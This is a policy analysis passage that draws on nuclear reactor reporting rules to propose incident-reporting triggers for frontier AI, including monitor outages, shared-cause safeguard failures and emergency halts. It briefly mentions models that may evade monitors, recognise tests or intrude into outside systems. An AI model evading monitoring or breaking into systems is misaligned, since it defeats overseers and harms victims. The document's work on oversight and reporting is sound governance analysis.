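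| Behaviour or capability outside the safety case | Unanalysed condition | The safety case or risk assessment | The developer | The European Code uses model reports, not incident reports |
| Loss of monitoring | Major loss of emergency assessment capability | A monitoring plan | The developer | New York's original RAISE Act, with evidence of increased risk |
| Behaviour the developer cannot explain | Follow-up information on plant behaviour "not understood" | The developer's earlier predictions | Nobody | Partly New York's original RAISE Act, which covered autonomous behaviour that no user requested |

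### Breaches of the developer's own framework

A breach of the safety framework would be the easiest of these events to make reportable, because New York and California already require compliance with it. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that does not comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty. Lawmakers would only have to add a duty to report breaches to the state.

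That duty would achieve little if the framework were too vague to breach. A company could hardly violate a promise to monitor its agents "appropriately", for example, unlike a promise to review every serious alert within four hours. An early print of New York's original bill required enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its protocol. The final act's list of required contents omits this requirement.

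Some of the reactor exceptions would transfer easily to AI. If staff tested a filter two days late and it worked, the developer would not have to report the delay. But it would be dangerous to copy the NRC's exemption for past conditions that the specification no longer prohibited by the time anyone discovered them. This exemption is reasonable for reactors because the NRC has to approve changes to the specification. An AI developer changes its own framework and has 30 days to publish a material change with its reasons. With the same exemption, it could relax a limit, then discover that it had breached the old limit a month earlier, and not have to report the breach.

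### Emergency halts

The reactor rules treat a manual shutdown much like an automatic one if plant conditions warranted it. The AI counterpart would be a decision to stop a training run, withdraw staff access to a model or suspend a public service because of a safety concern. A halt for a broken chip or a planned drill would not count. The baseline would be a written procedure, such as OpenAI's rule that staff must stop a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false.

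Some companies already loosely link emergencies to notifying the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the framework of xAI, which develops the Grok models. Under that framework, xAI may temporarily shut down systems or notify authorities "where warranted", but the summary includes no rule requiring xAI to notify authorities when it shuts a system down.

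A duty to report halts could make companies reluctant to halt. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by also requiring a company to report, as a breach of the framework, any time it kept running when its procedure required a stop. The company would then have to report either way. Halts that turned out to be false alarms could go into a periodic summary, much as reactor operators may report most invalid starts of safety systems by telephone within 60 days. The law would also have to require a halt procedure, because otherwise a developer without one could keep running and have nothing to report.

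### Lost safeguards, shared causes and lost monitoring

To decide whether a failed safeguard had a backup, a developer needs a list of the safeguards it relies on for each serious risk. New York's original RAISE Act covered critical failures of controls. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that these included controls on who can modify a frontier model. The act did not explain what made a failure critical. A list of safeguards would help settle that, because losing the only safeguard against a risk is worse than losing one of three.

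Identifying shared causes also requires a record of what the safeguards have in common. For example, two monitors may run on the same AI model, use the same log files or receive updates from the same team. Gomez and colleagues come close to this trigger by grouping incidents with a common cause and assessing their combined severity. They cite the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents in a similar way. Grouping helps only after several incidents have happened, whereas the reactor rule applies the first time one cause disables two sets of equipment.

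Loss of monitoring is the trigger best suited to a numerical threshold. The NRC lets each plant set its own threshold for failed emergency sirens because local conditions differ, but an AI company can count exactly how many sessions ran without a monitor and for how long. DORA already uses such thresholds, including more than 10 per cent of users affected and more than 24 hours of disruption. An AI regulator could, for example, require a report when more than 10 per cent of a service's agent sessions run unmonitored for over an hour. The threshold would depend only on the safeguard's availability, so nobody would have to estimate how much the outage had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

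### Events outside the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It could serve the same purpose for an AI system as a safety analysis does for a reactor, but requiring developers to report every departure from it would repeat a mistake from nuclear regulation. Reactor operators once had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, meaning the conditions its designers had planned for. NRC staff recommended deleting this trigger because in some cases it produced reports of little safety significance. Conditions significant to safety would still be reportable under other triggers, such as the one for an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety.

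AI models often do unplanned things, so an AI version would need a similar filter. It could cover only findings that contradict an assumption the safety case depends on. For example, if the safety case assumes that a model cannot tell a test from real use, evidence that it can should be reportable. An unexpected skill that contradicts no such assumption, such as playing chess well, should not be reportable.

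Even with a filter, the boundary of what must be reported would need regular review. In September 2024, more than 40 years after the Commission wrote the trigger for unanalysed conditions, NRC staff published a supplement to clarify their guidance on it.

Behaviour that the developer cannot explain is even harder to use as a trigger. Developers can seldom say in detail why a model produced a particular output, so on its own this trigger would cover nearly everything. The Code of Federal Regulations avoids this problem by requiring plants to report behaviour they do not understand only after another trigger has already required a call. AI rules could likewise require a developer reporting an emergency halt to state what it does not yet understand about the model's behaviour, without waiting for a diagnosis. Anthropic later withdrew its first explanation of its 2026 intrusions, which shows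 why a regulator should receive the open questions along with the company's account.

### A monitor that is off for six hours

Suppose a company runs an AI agent service that handles 100 million sessions a day. Monitor A reads each action an agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones. Monitor B does the same job using separate software. A faulty update switches off monitor A for six hours. Monitor B runs throughout, and nobody exploits the outage.

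Six hours is a quarter of a day, so about 25 million sessions run without monitor A. If A normally flags one session in 100,000, it would have flagged about 250 of them. If monitor B catches 90 per cent of those, about 25 sessions that A would have stopped get through.

The NRC exempts a single failure if a backup in the same system was working and could have done the same job. The developer would have to establish several facts before relying on this exception:

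- **The function.** Monitor B must be able to block actions before they take effect. If it only reviewed transcripts an hour later, it would be a useful second check but not a replacement for monitor A.
- **The coverage.** Monitor B must have been watching the same sessions. If it normally samples one session in ten, nine-tenths of the traffic had no backup.
- **The evidence.** The developer needs a recent test showing that monitor B worked. A green light on a dashboard shows only that the software was running.

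If all three hold, the outage is not reportable as a lost safety function, but it may still be reportable as a breach of the framework. If the framework allows monitor A to be off for no more than four hours, the developer exceeded that limit by two hours. Similarly, a reactor operator must report equipment that was out of service for longer than permitted, even if its backup worked.

The exception also depends on what counts as a backup. Part 53, the NRC's newer set of rules, is looser than the rule for existing reactors. According to eCFR, it exempts a single failure if "any other equipment" could have performed the function. An AI company could stretch those words to include a customer's firewall, or the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator should not accept that training as a backup, because developers install monitors in case it fails. The older wording, which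 counts only backups within the same system, is safer for AI.

Now suppose that both monitors use the same list of dangerous commands, and the faulty update deleted half of it. Both monitors keep running and report normal operation for six hours, but they miss the deleted commands. The developer would have to report this even if no agent misbehaved. The redundancy exception no longer applies, because monitor B could not catch those commands either, and the event also meets the trigger for a single cause that disables independent safeguards. If the 250 sessions involved the deleted commands, all 250 could have got through instead of 25.

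In a third version, the update reaches monitor A first, and staff notice the damage before monitor B receives it. By the logic of the NRC's pump example, whether the event is reportable depends on the company's procedure. If the procedure required a successful test on A before anyone updated B, the safeguard against a shared failure worked and no report is due. If B avoided the damage only because its update happened to run a day later, the event is reportable.

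The reactor rules also exempt some shared dependencies that are a natural or expected consequence of "the approved plant design". No authority has approved an AI developer's design, but the developer could still argue that the double failure was expected because its monitors had always shared a command list. Until an authority approves the design, AI rules should omit this exemption or limit it to dependencies that the developer disclosed to the regulator beforehand.

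If the AI company stored the transcripts, it has an advantage over a plant because it can repair monitor A and run it over the 25 million sessions to find what it missed. The report should include the result, but the reason for reporting remains, because the monitor was meant to stop harmful actions before they happened.

### Why a regulator cannot count every activation

A reactor operator must report most starts of a safety system, but an AI monitor would raise too many flags for each one to require a report. At 100 million sessions a day and one flag per 100,000 sessions, the invented service produces 1,000 flags a day, or 365,000 a year. That is more than 2,000 times the 165 written reports that all US power reactors together produced in 2024, only some of which were for sudden shutdowns. If an official spent ten minutes on each flag, a day's flags would take 167 hours, or about eight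 hours each for 21 people, every day of the year.

A reactor's safety systems should rarely have to start, so each start suggests that something had already gone wrong. An AI filter, by contrast, runs continuously and blocks requests as part of its ordinary operation, and many of its flags are false positives.

A regulator could instead sort flags by how many safeguards the behaviour got past. The daily and weekly figures here are again invented.

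| What happened | Frequency | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Flag proved harmless | 950 a day | A monthly total |
| First safeguard stopped a real problem | 50 a day | Monthly totals by type |
| First safeguard failed and another stopped the problem | 2 a week | A short written report on each |
| Every safeguard failed | Very rare | An immediate notification |

The third tier would produce about 104 reports a year, which a small office could read. These reports would describe the most informative near misses, because each one shows that a particular safeguard failed in real use.

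A reporting system needs a rule for counting repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If the same flaw lets 500 sessions past a filter, 500 separate reports would hide the shared cause. One report per cause, with the number of occurrences, would be easier to use.

For the common, minor events in the first two tiers, the useful signal is a change in the rate. If flags are independent of each other, a daily count that averages 1,000 will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, so fewer than one day in 100 should fall outside the range from 905 to 1,095. Real flags come in clusters, because one persistent user can set off dozens, so the normal range would be wider. A sustained rise to 1,300 would still deserve an explanation.

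A fall in the number of monitor flags would also trigger a report. If flags drop to 500 a day, the model may have improved or learned to avoid the monitor, or the monitor may have broken. A trend report would therefore need to include the number of sessions, the version of the monitor and the results of recent tests with planted misbehaviour. Without these, a company could halve its flag rate by making the monitor less sensitive, and the report wouldn't show it.

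Failure rates are a poor reporting trigger for rare events. If serious failures average two a week, a week with five or more will occur by chance two or three times a year. A regulator that waited for a clear trend would act too late, so developers should report each serious failure individually.

Gomez and colleagues propose a similar approach for harms that never form a single event. They cite OpenAI's 2025 finding that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. It would be useless to treat a rate like this as a permanent emergency, but ignoring it would leave out a serious harm. They suggest that companies agree on categories, measure them continuously and report when a rate exceeds a set tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. They warn that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection,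 probably from several developers.

A system built entirely on automated flag rates would also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Reports from staff and users therefore need their own channel.

### Capability thresholds, test scores and computing power

A regulator could try to use some quantities already measured for AI as limits. The most promising is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in every company policy it studied in 2024. They covered abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

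Two companies had policies in 2025, not required by any law, that treated a crossed threshold as a reason to tell the government. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic's framework provided for notifying a government entity if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, one of the framework's tiers. In its own framework, Google DeepMind said it "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk.

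Committee amendments described by the California State Assembly in 2025 would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they had done about it. The law that the California Legislature enacted instead requires large developers to define their thresholds and, when they release a model, to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. If a model crosses a threshold while only staff are using it, the state may learn of it months later, through a quarterly summary.

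Direct notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold would be useful because officials could prepare before release. But crossing a threshold shows what a model can do, not that anything has failed, just as a reactor operator that raises its plant's power output with permission has not had an incident. The notice also wouldn't alert officials if a monitor stopped working the following week.

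Evaluation scores look more like instrument readings. xAI's framework ties deployment to scores on specific benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. But it also allows for cases where the benefits of release outweigh the risks a benchmark has revealed, so a score above the limit does not necessarily stop a release. A score also depends on how testers prompt the model, which tools they give it and whether it recognises that it is being tested.

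Chance can affect whether a model exceeds the limit, too. If the limit is 50 per cent on a test of 200 questions, a model whose true success rate on such questions is 52 per cent will score below it about one time in four. A company that could choose among several runs could easily find one that required no report. A reporting rule based on scores would have to specify the test, the number of runs and how to combine them before the company saw any results.

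Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure and the least useful as a trigger. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations determine which models the laws cover, but a model's training compute doesn't change when its safeguards fail. Similarly, a nuclear plant's size may determine which rules apply to it but cannot show that a pump has seized. California's legislators acknowledged another limit in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future.

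### Objections and replies

Developers who write their own limits can choose ones they will never exceed. Gomez and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they warn that developers' self-set baselines will diverge without anyone examining the differences. A regulator could respond by standardising a few items and leaving the rest to the company. It could require every framework to name the safeguards for each serious risk, the longest permitted outage for each safeguard and the conditions for an emergency halt. It could also set its own maximum outage. New York is the most likely place to try this because its new office has rulemaking authority, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, though it is unclear whether that authority covers such requirements.

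A related objection is that strict frameworks would lead to more reports. A company that allows its monitor to be off for only one hour would have to report outages that a company with a 24-hour limit could leave unreported, so the careful company would look worse. In New York, it would also be admitting a violation that carries a penalty each time it reported. According to Wei and Heim, a system meant for learning loses reports if companies fear that the information will be used to fine them. Common minimum limits would remove part of the disadvantage of being strict, because every company would have to report the same long outages. For breaches of stricter limits that a company chose for itself, the regulator could promise not to seek a fine if the company reported promptly and nobody was harmed.

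Vague triggers can lead some readers to report nothing and others to report too much. Wei and Heim warn of both problems. American rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Some manufacturers denied that the defects concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problem. Thresholds set too low can overwhelm a regulator with reports of little value. Sidhu and colleagues add that broader duties would burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to review each report by hand. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* supports reporting by both developers and users, provided the system scales efficiently and gives them reasons to take part.

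A precisely worded rule can still leave a loophole. Wei and Heim also cite research on state laws that exempted stolen data from breach reporting if it was encrypted. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The redundancy exception for AI monitors could fail in the same way if it required only that a second monitor was running, not that it could do the job.

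Advocates of broad reporting reply that minor events can add up to a serious harm that no single report would reveal. This is a good argument for collecting totals, but it does not justify a separate report on every flag. Gomez and colleagues give a better reason to make some reports compulsory. Developers usually see the hazard first and have the least incentive to disclose it, while people who could judge the eventual harm cannot see the event that led to it. The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for failed safeguards, which a developer can identify from its own systems and outsiders may never detect.

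The NRC has revised its triggers several times since 1980, so an AI regulator does not need to cover everything at once. It could begin with the two triggers that need the least judgement (breaches of the framework and monitoring outages longer than a set time) and use the first year's reports to write examples for the others.

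## The cost of reporting, under-reporting and enforcement

The NRC's revisions to its reporting triggers have mostly removed events it no longer wanted reported. The latest round began with an industry petition in 2018 and reached a formal proposal in September 2026. During that time, NRC staff estimated what the telephone calls cost and disagreed about what the agency would lose without them.

### The amendments of 2000 and the petition of 2018

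In July 1998 the NRC invited comment on a general revision of its reporting rules. According to the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors*, the revision was meant to reduce or end reporting of events with little or no safety significance and to match the remaining requirements more closely to risk. After public meetings, the agency proposed a rule in July 1999. It published the final version, *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000), on 25 October 2000.

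The amendments extended the deadline for a written report from 30 days to 60 and created the category of events that plants report by telephone within eight hours. They dropped the trigger for any condition outside a plant's design basis and introduced the three-year cut-off for old events. They also added a trigger for a single cause that affects equipment in different systems.

On 2 August 2018 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sought a much larger cut when it petitioned the NRC to stop requiring any non-emergency calls. Operators would still have had to call about declared emergencies and file written reports. Of the 16 public comments the NRC received, 11 supported the petition, all from the institute and reactor operators. A joint comment from two private citizens supported it in part, while another citizen and a non-governmental organisation opposed it.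 The other two comments were off topic.

In July 2021 the Commission told its staff to start work on a rule, but not to shift the job of gathering and checking information from operators to the NRC's resident inspectors. The staff also had to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits, or if the change would unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of events at plants.

In June 2024, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), that would have deleted six of the triggers for telephone notifications and let operators submit some of the remaining notifications through an online portal. The draft did not change the rule on written reports, so the last column of the table shows what the NRC would still have received in writing.

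| Reason for the call | 2024 staff draft | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departure from the technical specifications | Keep | Yes |
| Shutdown the specifications require | Keep | Yes, if completed |
| Sudden reactor shutdown | Keep | Yes |
| Seriously degraded barrier or unanalysed condition | Keep, with clearer guidance | Yes |
| Emergency cooling water sent into the reactor | Delete | Yes |
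| Valid start of other listed safety systems | Delete | Yes |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | Delete | Yes |
| News release or notice to another agency | Delete | No |
| Contaminated person taken to hospital | Delete | No |
| Major loss of emergency assessment, response or communications | Delete | No |

### The proposed rule of September 2026

In *50.72 Proposed Rule*, a set of NRC slides, Sieracki expected the final version of the draft rule to reach the commissioners in February 2026. By that month, the agency had instead closed the draft's docket and merged the draft into a wider package on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight (docket NRC-2025-1138). The package carries out President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations.

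The merger shortened the schedule. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows a final date of February 2028 for the separate reporting rule and 23 November 2026 for the package. The November date was based on the NRC publishing the proposal in May, but the agency did not announce it until September.

Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists among the main changes a plan to "update requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear power plants", but does not say which triggers would change. The package would also revise the rules on reporting defects and cut routine reporting and record-keeping. The public had 30 days to comment after publication, half the period the staff had planned for the 2024 draft.

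The 2024 table therefore shows what the staff wanted, and the Commission may have chosen a different list since. The existing triggers apply until a final rule replaces them.

### What the calls cost

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimated that the 2024 draft would save a net $8.133 million in 2023 dollars, before discounting. Rewriting procedures, retraining staff and other one-off work would cost about $904,000. After that, the NRC, operators and state governments would together save about $9 million over the remaining lives of today's reactors.

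The saving is about $5,700 per reactor per year over the 1,431 reactor operating years assumed in the analysis. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in about nine minutes. With future savings discounted at 7 per cent a year, the total falls to about $3.7 million, and the staff were 90 per cent confident that it lay between $1.6 million and $6.1 million. Most of the uncertainty came from the number of calls operators would make.

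The change would have saved the NRC $5.1 million in running costs, more than the $4 million it would have saved the companies that petitioned for it. At the agency's labour rate of $143 an hour, the NRC's saving equals about 25 hours of staff time per reactor each year. These figures exclude written reports, of which operators submitted 165 in 2024, fewer than two per reactor.

Some of the reporting effort goes into calls that operators later withdraw. A plant with eight hours to report has to decide whether to call before its engineers have finished their analysis. At Wolf Creek in 2002, that analysis took two months. The staff considered longer deadlines, which would let operators rule out some events before calling, but expected only marginal savings from avoiding those calls.

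The analysis did not put a value on the information the NRC would lose. It listed "improvement in knowledge" among the matters that no option would affect, although event reporting is partly meant to improve knowledge. A single useful warning could outweigh a saving of $5,700 a year, but the staff did not estimate how often the deleted calls had provided one.

Reporting would probably be cheap for AI companies too. In the invented agent service described earlier, the regulator received about 104 short reports a year on safeguards that had failed in use. If each took 20 hours to prepare, the company would need one full-time employee, who would cost about $300,000 a year at the NRC's labour rate. Even at three times that rate, the cost would be less than 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Finding the failures would cost far more, but a careful company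 would have to do that anyway.

### Duplicate calls and lost information

According to the NRC staff's summary, the petition mainly argued that the calls duplicated other notifications and burdened operators without making the public safer. Resident inspectors usually hear of an event soon after it happens, and a written report then follows for most of the technical triggers. If the NRC does not need to act within hours, it can wait for the fuller written report.

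This argument holds for only three of the six deletions. In the other three cases, when an operator loses its emergency sirens, sends a contaminated worker to hospital or notifies another agency, the call is the only report the NRC's event-reporting rules require. The staff considered replacing the hospital call with a written report within 60 days, but recommended deleting the call outright.

According to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the two citizens who partly supported the petition proposed instead to remove redundant calls but keep those with no written counterpart, so that the public would still hear about the events. They admitted that they did not regularly read the notifications. The staff's draft would have deleted all three calls that their proposal would have kept.

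The public would also learn of many other events later. The NRC usually posts a telephone report on its website by the next business day, but a written report may arrive two months after the event. The NRC staff acknowledged that headquarters and the public would hear about some events late, and that events under the deleted triggers would no longer appear in the public list of notifications. In a case like Wolf Creek, where the plant was unsure about both its emergency generators, engineers might clear the equipment before a written report was due. Operators would see the lack of a notification as the removal of a false alarm, but the public, including people living nearby, would never know there had been a doubt.

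One NRC employee formally objected to the draft, arguing that it conflicted with the agency's principle of openness and would in practice shift work to the resident inspectors, which the Commission had forbidden. The employee also said that the staff had not shown how the agency could stay aware of events without relying on those inspectors, and had not fully considered new reactor designs.

An alternative from within the staff would have kept the three technical triggers and given operators more than eight hours to report. It would also have kept the required call when a plant loses emergency capabilities, or at least required more consultation with the states, which have to carry out measures such as evacuations. Commenters had told the NRC that Connecticut and Vermont might require the deleted calls under their own rules. Of the two, only Connecticut has an operating nuclear plant, Millstone,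 and the cost analysis assumed that Millstone would keep making every call.

The news release trigger, which has produced calls about sea turtles, has the strongest case for deletion. The case is weakest for the trigger on lost emergency capabilities, because other authorities depend on those capabilities and no written report would replace the call. The staff also relied on routine inspections to keep the NRC informed, and the Commission has since cut those inspections.

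### How the NRC punishes missing and misleading reports

The NRC sorts violations into four levels of severity, and its enforcement policy lists failure to make a required call or written report as an example of the lowest, Level IV. If the operator corrects the problem and the failure was not deliberate, inspectors normally record the violation without a fine. The agency treats a missing report more seriously if the information would have led it to change a decision or open a substantial inquiry.

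In 2025, the NRC could fine an operator up to $372,240 per violation per day. A written report 30 days late could in theory lead to a fine of more than $11 million, but the NRC does not normally fine operators for ordinary lateness. It also reduces penalties for operators that find and correct their own violations.

In August 2001, half a year before workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor head, the NRC asked plants how thoroughly they had inspected their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect again by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown. Its replies misled the NRC about earlier inspections, in which boric acid had hidden part of the head, and the NRC let the reactor run until that shutdown.

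In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, for violations that included operating with the leak and supplying incomplete and inaccurate information. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees. The case concerned answers to the NRC's questions rather than a missed event report, but the same principle applies. An honest report about the badly corroded reactor head would have led to a shutdown and a repair, but misleading the regulator led to a criminal investigation as well.

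The punishment came years after the offence, and only because workers happened to find the cavity. NRC inspectors were at the plant throughout but did not find it. Inspectors make concealment riskier because an operator can't be sure what they will notice, but they cannot replace employees who know the equipment and are willing to report problems.

Federal law protects workers who raise nuclear safety concerns from retaliation. Under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, a worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, also lets the agency take action against the employer. Both cover contractors' employees, and a worker does not have to show that an accident was likely.

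### Penalties and protection under the AI laws

The European Commission can impose by far the largest fines for AI reporting failures. For a provider of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both amounts are a tenth of those in the bill legislators passed in June 2025.

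| | Reactors | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $372,240 per violation per day (2025) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | NRC; Justice Department for crimes | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |
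| Protection for staff | Nuclear workers, including contractors' staff | EU whistleblower directive | Special protection for staff who handle the most serious risks | General state labour law |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Long record | Requests for information; formal investigations in preparation | Investigation of the Hugging Face hack | Not yet in force |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine in Europe is $600 million. In California it is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for one missing report would be at most $60 million in Europe and $100,000 in California. Actual fines would usually be lower than the maximum, because both laws tie the amount to the seriousness of the violation.

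Another gap in California's SB 53 is that its penalty section applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer would have to report to the state but would face no fine under the law for failing to do so.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to check what companies tell it. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers took effect only in August 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has no inspectors to send to AI companies, so the state relies largely on the attorney general to investigate after a problem becomes known. No authority is publicly known to have fined a developer for failing to report an incident.

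California law gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

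A server engineer who discovers that a monitor has been off for ten days might not qualify, because safety is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but the outage may not have broken any law. The nuclear rules would cover the engineer, because they protect workers of every kind and apply to safety concerns as well as proven violations.

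The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. As in California, the protection is of limited use when the law does not require anyone to report the event.

Money can also keep AI employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Even without such an agreement, staff at a fast-growing company may hold much of their wealth in its shares, so a disclosure that lowers the company's value would also cost them money.

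### Whether fear of exposure suppresses reports

A developer that reports an incident may face bad publicity, lawsuits and investigations, and may lose customers or investors. Developers sometimes disclose incidents despite these risks. All four companies whose models were found to have entered outside systems in 2026 disclosed it.

However, those cases are a poor guide to incidents that stay inside a company. Each had an outside victim who might have discovered it, so staying silent risked exposure. When a monitor fails and no model misbehaves, nobody outside the company can reveal the failure. OpenAI was also less forthcoming about the German website and RubyGems.

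OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most and have also attracted much of the official attention. The authorities had good reasons to ask questions, but another developer could conclude that disclosing less is safer.

Most reactor operators' reports are online, but the operators have less to lose from publicity than AI developers do. Many sell electricity to customers who have no practical way to avoid a particular plant, while a business can switch to another AI model in days. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits reactor operators' liability for a nuclear accident and requires them to carry insurance, so they know roughly the most they could owe. AI developers have no comparable limit, and a frank account of a failed safeguard could become evidence against them.

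One written report among 165 rarely makes news, and readers can see that well-run plants also file them. If California receives only two incident reports in a year, each will look like a scandal. A broader trigger would increase the number of reports and make each one less remarkable.

A company may want to hide an incident to protect its share price, but American securities rules require listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would care about it, so a serious safety failure with no financial effect could go undisclosed. Private companies do not have this duty.

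California's confidentiality rules ease developers' fear of publicity, but they do little for a company worried mainly about lawsuits, because they do not stop the attorney general from seeking a penalty or a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own records in court.

Aviation offers pilots limited immunity for reporting their own violations. They can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots do not have to confess to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the punishment. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent earlier violation.

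An AI law could give similar protection to a developer that promptly reported a safeguard failure before anyone was hurt. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or repeats of a failure the company had promised to fix, because a company could then keep running unsafe systems as long as it reported them. Victims should still be able to sue. Immunity from fines would do little for a developer in California, where the fine is already small, but it could matter a great deal in Europe. These measures would not help when a company had decided to conceal an incident, so the authorities also need inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

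### Starting broad and pruning later

The NRC's first list was broad, so the agency could tell from the calls it received which items to remove. An authority that starts with a narrow list can't tell from its reports which items to add, because its files don't include events that no one had to report. California might never learn how many monitoring failures its definition excludes.

Evidence can reach legislators in other ways. The Hugging Face break-in exposed gaps in SB 53, but only because the victim announced the attack and the developer admitted its part.

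Starting with broad reporting triggers also has drawbacks. Companies may lose patience with a regulator that collects reports and does nothing with them, and unnecessary triggers can be slow to remove. Eight years passed between the nuclear industry's petition and the proposed rule of 2026. AI systems change too quickly for such a delay, so an AI law should set a date for the first review, perhaps two years after reporting begins. The regulator could then count how many reports under each trigger led to a question, a warning to other developers or a change in a safeguard.

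Reviews also need participants who represent the people who use the information. Most of the comments on the 2018 petition came from the companies that make the telephone reports, and the few private citizens who took part had no comparable stake. The value of a warning is also harder to calculate than the hours spent reporting. An AI regulator could directly ask other developers, security researchers and emergency planners which reports they had used.

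Before a regulator drops a required report as a duplicate, it should check that another channel will provide the same information and will still exist in a few years. Three of the six calls in the NRC's draft had no matching written report, and the inspections meant to fill that gap have since become shorter and less frequent.
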